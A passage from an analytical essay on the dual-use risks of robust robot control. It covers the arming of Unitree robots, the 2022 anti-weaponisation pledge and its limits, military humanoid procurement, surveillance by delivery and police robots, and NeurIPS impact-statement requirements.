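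Voluntary refusals stop a buyer only if every supplier refuses. If ten manufacturers each turned away a buyer who wanted to arm the robots nine times out of ten, and decided independently, all ten would refuse with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the buyer would find a supplier about 65% of the time. If one manufacturer sells to armies as a matter of policy, the armies it accepts will always find a supplier.

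### Unitree's robots in Chinese military videos

Unitree is the hardest test of the pledge, because it signed and its robots have repeatedly appeared with weapons on them. In August 2022, before the letter, the company denied reports that Russian forces were using its Go1 robot, according to the encyclopaedia article *Unitree Robotics*.

The fullest account of what came later is a July 2025 investigation by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree quadrupeds in a joint exercise with Cambodia. A soldier told the broadcaster that the machine could replace people in reconnaissance and in striking targets. In April 2025, the Chinese military released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with Unitree's Go2 logo fires an automatic rifle. That July, a vocational college in Chongqing displayed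 one Unitree robot with a rifle and another that launched a rocket across an athletics field.

The pictures alarmed American politicians. Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* that in June 2024 lawmakers asked the US military to examine the threat from rifle-carrying robot dogs. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, a robot with wheels on its legs, later appeared in joint drills in Mongolia in the summer of 2026.

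Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military. The videos do not refute this, because they show that soldiers had the robots and put guns on them, but not who supplied the robots or whether Unitree helped. Almost anyone can buy a Unitree quadruped, and Kharon puts the price at under $3,000, compared with $75,000 for Boston Dynamics' Spot. US Marines bought one and test-fired a rocket launcher from it in the autumn of 2023, and nobody takes that as evidence that Unitree was arming them.

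Kharon's procurement records are more damaging. At least eight of Unitree's university customers hold government or military licences for classified defence work, and at least five are on US or Canadian export-control lists. In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, the North University of China stated that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The records do not show that Unitree saw this statement, or that the university ever armed the robot. But Unitree had promised to review its customers' plans when possible, and this university is well known in China for weapons research, so Unitree should at least have asked how it planned to use the robot.

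Unitree did not reply to Kharon's questions, but little can be inferred from its silence, because China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what companies may say about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree could not disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots without breaking the law. A Chinese signatory that kept the pledge would therefore be unable to prove that it had.

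The signatories never announced a penalty. The US government acted against Unitree on national security grounds in June 2026, when the Pentagon added it to its list of Chinese military companies. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reports that Unitree's main North American distributor now plans to build its own robots in New York. Unitree's shares still rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai that August, according to Understanding AI.

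### The American research inside a Chinese robot

Unitree's prices are low partly because of research that the US military paid for. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that the company based its most successful quadrupeds on work financed by the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes, citing a former defence official and three leading researchers from the project. One of the researchers, Ben Katz, who helped to develop the Mini Cheetah robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter".

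A match that close is much better evidence of copying than the similar algorithms in Scaramuzza's and Elbit's drones, because few teams would arrive at the same leg length independently. The Royal Australian Air Force notes in a summary of the case that the researchers had published their work openly, so the copying was not necessarily theft. Frey and colleagues say that open releases of motor designs helped start the boom in quadrupeds, and they list Unitree's robots among the results.

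In its early years, Unitree fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" well. A mechanical engineer founded it in 2016, and it nearly collapsed the next year. Such a company can build a good robot from a published design but would struggle to pay for the research behind it. However, Unitree mostly took hardware designs, so a ban on publishing robust controllers would still have left the motor and leg designs public.

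The US Army funded university research, Unitree, a civilian company in China, used the results to make a cheap robot, and the Chinese army mounted rifles on Unitree's robots. This could have happened without the researchers or Unitree intending it. Unitree's 2022 pledge not to arm its robots came too late to influence the design.

### Humanoids that armies want and do not yet have

Robot dogs already walk well enough to carry a gun across a training ground. Humanoids are less mature, so better control could make more of a difference to their military use. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents on this use (Baptista, 2026, *From dance floor to war*). Chinese work on military humanoids gathered pace in 2025 and 2026.

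The documents include both ambitious plans and fairly small purchases:

- In an August 2025 paper, researchers from China's National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on a building by troops and six robots, using equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years.
- In May 2025, the army invited bids to supply one humanoid, with installation and training. Reuters could not establish whether anyone won the contract.
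- In June 2026, the army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they can cross.
- Norinco, a state-owned arms company, advertises a humanoid called Fuxi for sentry duty and reconnaissance, which a person can operate remotely.

Reuters found no evidence that any operational Chinese unit has an armed humanoid. Baptista writes that the machines still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, named movement, perception and intelligence as unsolved problems, and predicted that humanoids would "stream onto the battlefield" once those problems were solved and production became cheap.

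The argument that unreliability slows military use is more convincing here than it was for drones. Armies say they want the machines but that they do not work well enough, and university laboratories are trying to fix some of the same faults. A remotely operated robot does not need to choose its own targets, but an operator cannot balance a humanoid by hand, so even Fuxi needs a good controller. Still, the recent Chinese work concentrates on perception, manipulation and training data. If those problems take longer to solve than walking, faster progress on walking will not lead to an armed humanoid any sooner. Armies also have alternatives to humanoids. Juo-Min Chou, a defence researcher in Taiwan, told Baptista that robots with four legs, tracks or wheels would generally be cheaper for simple reconnaissance and transport.

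The United States is interested as well. In 2025, the US Army launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million available for follow-on contracts. Foundation, a San Francisco company that did not sign the 2022 letter, is openly developing a humanoid called Phantom for soldiers' work. How far it has got is unclear:

- Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) reported in June that Foundation was trying out armed Phantoms with the US military and in Ukraine.
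- In August, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said that the company was talking to the Air Force, Navy, Army and Department of Homeland Security and starting to negotiate contracts. The department replied that it had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026).
- In September, Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, reported that Foundation had recently signed a $24 million Pentagon contract.
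- In November, Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported that federal records and experts disputed the company's claims about Pentagon contracts and battlefield deployments.

The Department of Homeland Security is not part of the Pentagon, so its denial does not settle whether the $24 million contract exists. The dispute over federal records is more serious, since a contract of that size would normally appear in them. Until someone produces the contract, Phantom is better evidence of a company's sales ambitions than of military purchases.

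A much smaller but better documented contract involves Agility, which signed the pledge. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026), the US Air Force awarded Asylon Robotics $1,999,698 on 1 December 2026 to add Agility's humanoid, Digit, to a fleet of inspection robots at a base in Georgia. The fleet checks in aircraft, including F-15 fighters, for maintenance. Digit will carry no weapon, so Agility is keeping its pledge even though the robot will help keep warplanes flying.

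### Boston Dynamics goes to Congress

Boston Dynamics now sells to armed forces. Jason Fiorillo, the company's chief legal officer, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that American and allied militaries use its robots to deal with improvised bombs, guard valuable sites and enter dangerous spaces (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026). He also called advanced mobile robots dual-use, saying that a robot that can navigate complex environments "will eventually be useful in the battlefield".

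He said this to persuade Congress that the US robotics industry matters to national security and deserves a national strategy, with tax incentives and government orders, not to argue for caution. The Pentagon used the term in much the same way in the 1980s. His testimony also supports one step in the arms-race argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in which rival states come to see robotics as a critical defence technology.

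Much of the testimony is about Unitree, which had signed the pledge with Boston Dynamics in 2022 and had since taken much of Boston Dynamics' university market. Fiorillo therefore had a commercial interest in describing Unitree as a threat, but some of his examples are easy to check. He pointed to Throwflame, a company that sells a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, and said the robot was obviously a rebranded Unitree. If he is right, an American customer can buy a signatory's robot with a weapon already attached.

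In 2022, the signatories asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of their robots. Nearly four years later, Fiorillo was still asking for "clear prohibitions on misuse", as part of a national framework that would override some state rules. The bills he named, H.R. 7334 in the House and S. 4686 in the Senate, would set up a commission to recommend policies for the industry's growth. The commission could propose a ban on privately owned armed robots, but neither bill, as he described it, would impose one. If Congress overrode state rules on the sale and use of robots before agreeing on a federal ban, it might remove protections without replacing them.

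### How two reviews of the field discuss weapons

Researchers have also taken positions, and two large reviews of legged robotics do so quite differently. Ha and colleagues end their 2024 survey with a discussion of the field's impact on society. They urge their fellow researchers to take an active part in debates about regulation, and warn that companies and armed forces may talk about ethics mainly to protect their image. They think academics can help stop powerful interests from making regulation ineffective.

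Ha and colleagues call lethal autonomous weapons a dangerous application of general-purpose robots and say that attempts to weaponise quadrupeds have already begun. They ask whether a machine that cannot suffer should decide to kill, and who would be responsible for its mistakes. They quote a call by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic for a pre-emptive ban, and cite the 2022 letter in support, describing it as condemning any use of weaponised mobile robots.

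That overstates the letter. The signatories did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons, and their promise does not cover robots designed as weapons. But the letter is also broader than the survey's argument in one way, because it covers remote-controlled robots. If a soldier was steering the Go2 and firing its rifle, most of the objections to letting a machine decide would not apply, but Unitree would still have broken the pledge if it had armed the robot or helped to arm it.

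Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, wrote the ethics section of Frey and colleagues' July 2026 review. He covers more topics than Ha and colleagues do, including unemployment, care for older people, friendship with machines and the racial and gender politics of humanoids. In two sentences on war, he writes that legs may expand the roles robots can take on, then lists critics' allegations that military robots lower the barriers to killing and the threshold of conflict, and that autonomous weapons blur responsibility and violate the human rights of enemy soldiers. He does not say there which of these criticisms he accepts.

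The policy section, by the Oxford researcher Maike Osborne, calls for international coordination and singles out "the potential for lethal legged robots". But it also recommends stricter regulation for robots with more abilities, and minimal oversight for robots that can only walk. The rifle-carrying Go2 in the Chinese videos is one of the most obviously dangerous uses of a legged robot, but it would fall into the most lenient category because the robot itself can only walk, unless a separate rule covered what people attach to it.

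In their reviews, Ha and colleagues want researchers to influence the rules, and Frey and colleagues want developers and researchers to stay alert to possible harms. Neither group asks researchers to withhold methods or code. Influencing the rules is the more useful advice, if only because researchers can tell whether they have done it.

### Published methods and cheap robots

Marco Hutter, who co-wrote the 2026 review, led the ETH Zurich group that developed ANYmal, the quadruped that ANYbotics sells. After his group's robots had won DARPA's underground contest, he told Swissinfo that "in principle, any technology can be misused". That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which technologies need safeguards. ANYbotics evidently thinks its own robots do, since its contracts ban armed military use.

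That kind of safeguard depends on selling few robots at high prices to customers the company knows. Frey and colleagues put large quadrupeds such as Spot at $30,000 to $90,000, and a company can question the buyer before a sale of that size. It cannot do so for a robot that costs less than $3,000 and reaches its owner through a distributor. The individuals with makeshift weapons who worried Playter are therefore among the people the pledge is least able to stop, since all they need from the manufacturer is a robot that keeps its balance.

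An army needs more, including spare parts, secure radios and a robot that works every time. A manufacturer's refusal could delay it by months, but the US Army can buy from Ghost Robotics, and China's can buy from Norinco. A manufacturer also cannot take away the control method, because the algorithms are public and engineers can train a walking policy on consumer-grade hardware. An army with a few roboticists could replace the software on any quadruped whose motors it can command.

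The pledge does limit what the signatories' own engineers work on. They will not design gun mounts, tune a controller for recoil or help a customer work out why the robot falls over when it fires. A weapons maker has to get that work done elsewhere, which may cause a short delay. The pledge also gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Kharon's findings about the North University of China would be much less embarrassing for a company that had made no such promise.

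The signatories also asked every researcher to promise not to "build, authorize, support, or enable the attachment of weaponry" to such robots. A researcher who made that promise could publish a controller for walking over rubble but not one for keeping a robot steady while it fires a rifle, even though the two controllers might be almost identical.

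## Delivery and patrol robots as surveillance machines

The 2022 pledge does not cover surveillance, and robots can be used for surveillance without added hardware. A delivery robot carries cameras to avoid people, kerbs and cars, and whoever holds the images can later use them for other purposes.

### From sensing to recording

A robot has to sense its surroundings to move safely, but it does not strictly have to record them. Its software can detect a pushchair in a camera image, steer around it and discard the image a moment later. Companies have other reasons to store video, such as keeping evidence of accidents. Serve Robotics, whose pavement robots deliver for Uber Eats and DoorDash, says in the Australian addendum to its *Privacy Notice* (2026) that the cameras "continuously record or otherwise monitor" the street. The company says it needs this to avoid obstacles, protect its robots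 from theft and have evidence after an accident.

Storing footage helps robot control indirectly. Serve also uses what its robots collect to develop better navigation and train AI models, which may make later robots more reliable. Some video has to leave the robot anyway, because remote staff supervise the fleet and can take over when a robot gets stuck.

### A failed theft in Hollywood

The best-documented case of police using delivery-robot footage began in February 2023, when two men in Hollywood tried to steal a Serve robot. The robot left the scene by itself, and police arrested the men. In March, the robot's remote driver emailed the video to an officer, and in July, Serve uploaded footage in response to a subpoena. Both men were convicted. 404 Media reported the case in *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, using emails it obtained through a public-records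 request.

404 Media describes the March email as proactive, but Serve's head of communications said police had asked for the video before the company deleted it. A detective on the case wrote that there would have been no way to identify the men without the video.

According to *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"* (Quintana, 2023), the Los Angeles police responded that robot companies give them footage only when the company is the victim of a crime. The emails are consistent with that, since the other incidents in them, such as a motorist repeatedly ramming a robot, were also offences against the companies. There is good evidence that police have used a robot's video to solve a crime against its owner, but nothing in these emails shows that they have used the fleet to watch the public.

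Chris Gilliard, a surveillance researcher, asked 404 Media what would happen if police wanted footage of a particular area. Serve's chief executive had just published principles that ruled out using the robots for surveillance, but the principles did not cover how the company would answer such a request.

At Arizona State University, two students who had been drinking took a robot belonging to Starship, another delivery company, into their dormitory. Starship told police that the robot had been idle and had not filmed them, but it handed over data about the robot's movements, including evidence of "vertical movement". Police said the students had put the robot in a lift, and arrested them on felony theft charges, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize* (2024). A robot has to measure its own motion to control itself, so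 a company that stopped storing video could still have movement data.

Recordings can also help people hurt by robots. At the same university, a Starship robot reversed into an employee and knocked her over. Police later obtained video of the collision that supported her account.

### The companies' policies in 2025 and 2026

At the time of the Hollywood case, Serve's privacy policy dated from 2021 and was mainly about its customers. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (November 2025) covers the robots explicitly, and the October 2026 version has the same wording on them. Serve lists video, audio and "pedestrian movement patterns" among the data its robots collect. It promises to give robot recordings to the authorities only "in response to valid legal process", such as a subpoena.

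That is stricter than what happened in March 2023, but a later clause, on sharing information in general, allows disclosure to protect the company's own "rights, property, or safety". Serve could argue that this clause lets it email police about a stolen robot without waiting for a subpoena.

Neither version specifies how many days Serve keeps robot video. Both describe state privacy rights, including the right to request deletion, but exclude information collected in public spaces from those rights. A Californian customer can therefore ask Serve to delete her contact details, but the company does not offer a passer-by the same right over video of her face.

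Serve gives Australians more privacy protection. In its Australian addendum, which took effect in September 2026, Serve says that it does not use facial recognition, that microphones record only when particular events trigger them, and that each robot carries a visible notice with a QR code. Anyone who thinks a robot has recorded them can make a request or complain. Serve's robots need much the same cameras in Sydney as in Los Angeles, so this extra protection comes from law and company policy.

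The *Privacy Policy* (2022) of Coco, Serve's main rival in Los Angeles, applies to people's use of its service, and merely walking past a robot is not using the service. The rules can also change when a new operator takes over. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Avride is taking over 21 American campuses that Starship used to serve. Students on those campuses will be around a different company's cameras, whether or not they ever order a meal.

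### The Chicago lawsuits

Two customers in Chicago sued the delivery robot companies Coco and Serve on 9 October 2026 under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written consent before a company collects scans of face or hand geometry. According to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*, the customers allege that the robots' cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) captured three-dimensional measurements of their faces and hands as they collected their food. They also allege that, for AI training, Coco shares robot data with OpenAI and Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies.

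Both companies deny the claims (Heather, 2026, *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*). Coco says it has never collected biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says its systems are not designed to identify anyone.

Much may depend on what counts as a scan of a face. A lidar that can tell a hand from a lamp post has in some sense measured the hand, but it may record far too few points to tell one person's hand from another's. According to its own notice, Serve trains AI on robot data and shares some "marketing and analytics data" with third parties. The notice does not confirm that anybody extracts face geometry, which is the central issue in the case. If the customers win, the law would allow $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Damages on that scale would give a company a strong reason to blur or discard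 images of people.

### Police robots in New York and elsewhere

Patrol robots, unlike delivery robots, are built to watch people. In 2018, Huntington Park, California, agreed to a three-year, $240,000 lease of a K5, a 300-pound wheeled robot made by Knightscope. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, the robot compared faces and number plates with police databases and alerted officers to matches. In *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*, an article for the digital-rights group EFF, Guariglia (2021) called such a machine a "robot snitch" that looks like a rolling trash can.

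The New York Police Department (NYPD) caused a larger controversy with a robot that had no face recognition. In 2020, it leased Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and named it Digidog. Videos from early 2021 showed the robot at a home invasion in the Bronx and later in a public-housing building in Manhattan. Critics, including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, objected to the surveillance of poor neighbourhoods and to the cost. The department ended the lease that April, months before it was due to expire.

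In April 2023, the city's next mayor, Eric Adams, announced the robot's return, and the police bought two for about $750,000. A week after the announcement, the fire department sent its own Spot into a collapsed parking garage in Lower Manhattan, where the floors were too unstable for firefighters. The two departments were using the same model of robot, with the same walking controller, for policing and rescue.

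Adams announced a K5 for the police at the same time. From September 2023, it patrolled the Times Square subway station at night with officers alongside it. The police had retired it by February 2024. In December 2024, police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou were filmed patrolling with the RT-G, a spherical robot that can roll through mud and water.

New York's rules for these machines are mostly about data. Under the NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras Impact and Use Policy* (2023), officers may watch live video from such cameras, but the department stores only the video from the "autonomous security robot", which it keeps for 30 days. Knightscope's *Privacy Policy* uses the same term for its own robots and sets the same maximum. The NYPD policy also rules out facial recognition, which Huntington Park had paid for on nearly the same robot and used to match faces against a police database.

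### Stairs, rain and long shifts

The New York cases also show that control affects where a robot can go. A K5 cannot climb stairs, a serious handicap in a subway station, while a Spot can follow a corridor, go up a stairwell and look round the corner. Other abilities depend less on control, or not at all.

| Ability | Where it mainly comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Climbing stairs, crossing rubble | Legs and a robust walking controller |
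| Working in heavy rain or frost | Waterproofing and batteries, with some help from control |
| Running for hours without help | Batteries, navigation and control |
| Recognising a face or number plate | Perception software and a database to compare with |
| Looking up where someone was last month | Stored video and the policy on deleting it |
| Giving footage to police | Company policy and law |

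Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy* page advertises a running time of 14 hours, protection from heavy rain, and temperatures from −20 to 45 °C. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that Serve launched 50 robots in Chicago in September 2025. If all 50 ran for 14 hours a day, they would spend a total of 700 hours a day on the city's pavements. Running for only seven hours each would halve that total, and having to stay in when it rained would reduce it further.

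More reliable robots also need fewer people to look after them. Suppose a robot gets stuck once an hour and a remote worker takes five minutes to free it. One worker can then look after at most 12 robots. If better navigation and control mean that each robot gets stuck only once every ten hours, the same worker can look after up to 120. Huntington Park's K5 lease costs about $9 per hour of patrol if the robot runs day and night, but $18 if it spends half its time broken down or charging. More robust robots therefore make both deliveries and mobile surveillance cheaper.

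Better robot control has a limited effect on surveillance because a city that wants to watch a street can put a camera on a pole, which needs no controller. It matters most where there are no fixed cameras, such as in stairwells, on building sites and in places that police want to inspect at short notice. Recent failures on pavements were also not obviously failures of control. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within 48 hours, as Popular Science reported. Serve's remedy, according to GRASP Lab, was to make its robots behave differently near bus shelters, which depends mainly on maps and perception.

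### From vision papers to surveillance patents

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in Nature in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues measured the link between published perception research and surveillance. They collected papers from one long-running computer-vision conference and the patents that cite them. The totals were more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

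The study found that five times as many papers were linked to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The researchers also read a random subset of 100 papers and patents by hand. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in this subset extracted data about people. The data could cover faces and limbs, daily activities such as shopping, or the homes, streets and offices people use. The United States and China produced far more of the papers behind surveillance patents than any other country.

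Reading the papers by hand mattered because their wording can mislead. Authors often call whatever their software detects an "object", even when it is a person. Cheng told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences.

The study has several limits:

- The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference grew a great deal over the same period. If it had published five times as many papers, the share linked to surveillance would not have changed at all.
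- "Data about people" is a broad category. Software that stops a delivery robot from hitting a pedestrian has to detect the pedestrian, so it would count.
- A patent that cites a paper may not depend on it. Applicants and patent examiners cite papers as background, and companies never build many of the things they patent.
- With only 100 documents in the subset, the percentages could be off by up to about ten points, though this would hardly change the picture.

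*Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition. It covers English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 and counts only work on algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to surveil individuals or groups. CSET adds that people often use these algorithms for harmless purposes like tagging friends in photos. Publication counts also leave out classified work and research that companies don't publish.

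Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for robot control. Some control researchers mention surveillance in their impact statements, but this shows only their concerns, not how their work was used. The method of Kalluri and colleagues would also be harder to apply. A vision patent usually has to describe what the software detects, such as a face, but a control patent can describe a more stable drone without mentioning what it carries or whom it follows. A researcher would probably learn more by starting from surveillance robots already on sale and tracing their controllers back to published work.

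Until somebody does this, the 90% figure should not be applied to control, because it is evidence about a delivery robot's cameras and only very weak evidence about how the robot controls its movement.

### Fooling the camera and tripping the robot

Albert, Penney, Schneier and Kumar argued in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that making a recognition system more robust is not necessarily an improvement for everyone. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make a model fail, and of defences against those attacks. In a typical attack, a pattern on a pair of glasses causes face-recognition software to mistake the wearer for somebody else.

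They argue that the attacker could be a protester whose government photographs demonstrations, as well as the criminal engineers usually imagine. The glasses then protect her, and hardening the model against them removes that protection. Journalists or campaigners could also use attacks that reveal a model's training data to find out whether a company had trained it on people's photographs without permission. Hardening a model therefore shifts power towards whoever runs it. They do not conclude that the research should stop, but suggest measures for machine learning similar to the efforts to hold sellers of commercial spyware to human-rights standards.

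One can reply that the same hardening usually affects other people besides the protester, for example by stopping someone from making a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Trick glasses are also a poor safeguard, because they protect only people who know about them and may stop working after the next software update. A ban on face recognition at demonstrations protects everybody there, which is a good reason to prefer laws to glasses. But a ban is less helpful to people in countries where the government that would have to pass it is also the one photographing protesters.

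The mathematics carries over to control almost unchanged. A common way to train a robust recogniser is to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the size of the model's error. The disturbance $\delta$ can have any size up to $\epsilon$, and training prepares the model for the worst one. Robust reinforcement learning likewise prepares a controller for the worst environment in a set.

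The political argument applies less well to delivery robots. A person chose the pattern on the glasses to avoid being recognised, whereas the wind and wet leaves that disturb a delivery robot are not anyone's attempt to resist it. A controller that copes with them therefore does not take away anyone's defence.

Coco told the Los Angeles police that people occasionally block its robots or try to break into them. A patrol robot trained with random shoves may keep its balance when a protester pushes it, which removes one way of resisting it. But pushing a robot does little to prevent surveillance, since the camera keeps working. The two men in Hollywood who had their hands on the robot were convicted on the evidence of its video.

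Stairs are a better parallel. They happen to give people on the fourth floor of a building without a lift some privacy from wheeled robots, and a robust walking controller removes it. The police may still need a warrant to enter a flat, but a landing or shared corridor often has weaker legal protection. In those spaces, the argument of Albert and colleagues does apply to control, as does their preference for rules about who may use the technology. A rule about when police may send a robot upstairs would protect residents without reducing the fire department's robot's ability to climb.

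## The NeurIPS impact-statement requirement and its successors

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Papers on robust reinforcement learning often appear there, as do some on robot policies, so the requirement gave researchers in these areas a reason to think about weapons and surveillance, even if nobody in their laboratory had raised the subject. A year later, the organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist.

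### How the requirement began

In 2018, Hecht and colleagues proposed that computer scientists discuss the good and bad consequences of their work whenever they submit a paper (recounted in Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022). NeurIPS adopted a version of this idea in 2020. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes the organisers' reasoning that, because machine learning was having a growing effect on society, researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits. For robust control, concerns about misuse and failure can conflict, as the brake argument and the accident argument do.

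The short official guidance required authors to cover both positive and negative consequences in a statement that did not count towards the page limit. If the work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, they could write that a statement was not applicable. Many papers on robust control could qualify for that exemption. Reviewers had to check whether the statement was adequate, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper for a poor statement alone.

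NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review. The organisers appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for reasons such as an undue risk of harm. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 were flagged and technically strong enough to go to the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic data. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020, which seems to conflict with those four rejections.

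Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement with the review boards that oversee experiments on people, which Heckman wanted to extend to robotics. A review board examines a project before it starts, but usually considers only the people taking part. NeurIPS considered all later uses of the work, but only after the research was finished. Its reviewers could have rejected a paper on a drone controller they thought too dangerous, but the researchers would already have built the controller and might well have posted the paper online.

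### What 1,898 statements contained

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The mean length was 169 words, about seven sentences. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

About 10% of papers effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous and classed 45 as opt-outs. Classing all 74 as opt-outs would have raised the rate to about 11%, and classing none would have lowered it to about 7%, so the figure does not depend much on their judgement.

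Theory papers opted out of writing an impact statement most often, at 25%, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The other three-quarters of theory papers included one, although the organisers had told theorists they need not. Surveillance patents cite computer vision papers, but that field's statements were only of average length (166 words). Statements in language processing papers averaged 223 words, even excluding the GPT-3 paper.

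Ashurst and colleagues also counted words across all 1,898 statements. Dividing a word's count by 1,898 gives an upper limit on the share of statements containing it, since some authors used the word more than once.

| Word | Occurrences | Largest possible share of statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 309 | 16% |
| Autonomous | 240 | 13% |
| Malicious | 113 | 6% |
| Surveillance | 79 | 4% |

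At least 96% of the impact statements did not use the word "surveillance", though some may have described it in other words. Ashurst and colleagues list the most common application words, down to "industry" with 73 occurrences, and neither "weapons" nor "military" is among them.

The count for "robust" is weak evidence about dual use, because it would rise by one whether an author wrote that a robust controller prevents crashes or that it makes armed drones harder to stop. Many others probably used the word in its technical sense, without considering social effects.

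According to Ashurst and colleagues, Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 impact statements and found that robustness and reliability was a theme in 21% of them. Only bias was more common, at 24%, while privacy came up in 19%. With a sample this size, the 21% could be off by four or five percentage points. The figure also does not separate authors who saw robustness as a benefit from those who saw a risk in it, or from those who worried that their own method was not robust enough.

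Authors wrote somewhat more about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without using a synonym of "positive". The real imbalance may be larger.

### From statement to checklist

The organisers of the 2021 conference replaced the separate impact statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had wanted both more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impact. The checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics and limitations as well as harm to society. Authors could answer "no" to a question without risking rejection for it.

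Discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss social impacts, but Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could use it for another experiment instead.

The checklist is still in use. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) include the current questions and guidelines in full in *PACE*, a paper on robot arms. Their method decides how much of a planned movement a robot carries out before looking at the scene again, and raised the success rate on real robots from 50.7% to 70.4%. They answered "No" to the question of whether the paper discusses positive and negative impacts on society, and explained in one sentence that harm would mainly come from deploying more capable robots without proper safety controls. The checklist thus led them to name a risk that the paper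 itself does not discuss.

The guidelines acknowledge that much research is foundational and not tied to an application. But where a paper has "a direct path to any negative applications, the authors should point it out." This rule, the direct-path test for short, comes with a pair of examples about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio:

- If researchers improve the quality of generative models, they can legitimately point out that people could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation.
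- If researchers devise a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks, they need not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

The guidelines do not define "direct", and the examples allow two readings. The first is that a path is direct if few steps separate the work from the harm. Someone with a better image generator can make a deepfake at once, whereas someone with a better optimiser must first train a generator. The second is that a path is direct if the work is specific to a kind of use that includes the harm. A better optimiser is not specific in this way, because it helps with everything people do with neural networks, including making deepfakes.

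### The direct-path test on three kinds of control research

A theorem in robust RL is most like the generic optimiser, and it is exempt under both readings. A weapons maker who read Wang and colleagues' results on how conservative robust policies become would still need an algorithm, a simulator, a drone and a lot of engineering. None of this is more specific to weapons than to warehouses.

A theoretical paper from 2026 gives a real example. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who is unsure of the right reward $r$ and prepares the policy for the worst reward in a set $\mathcal{U}$:

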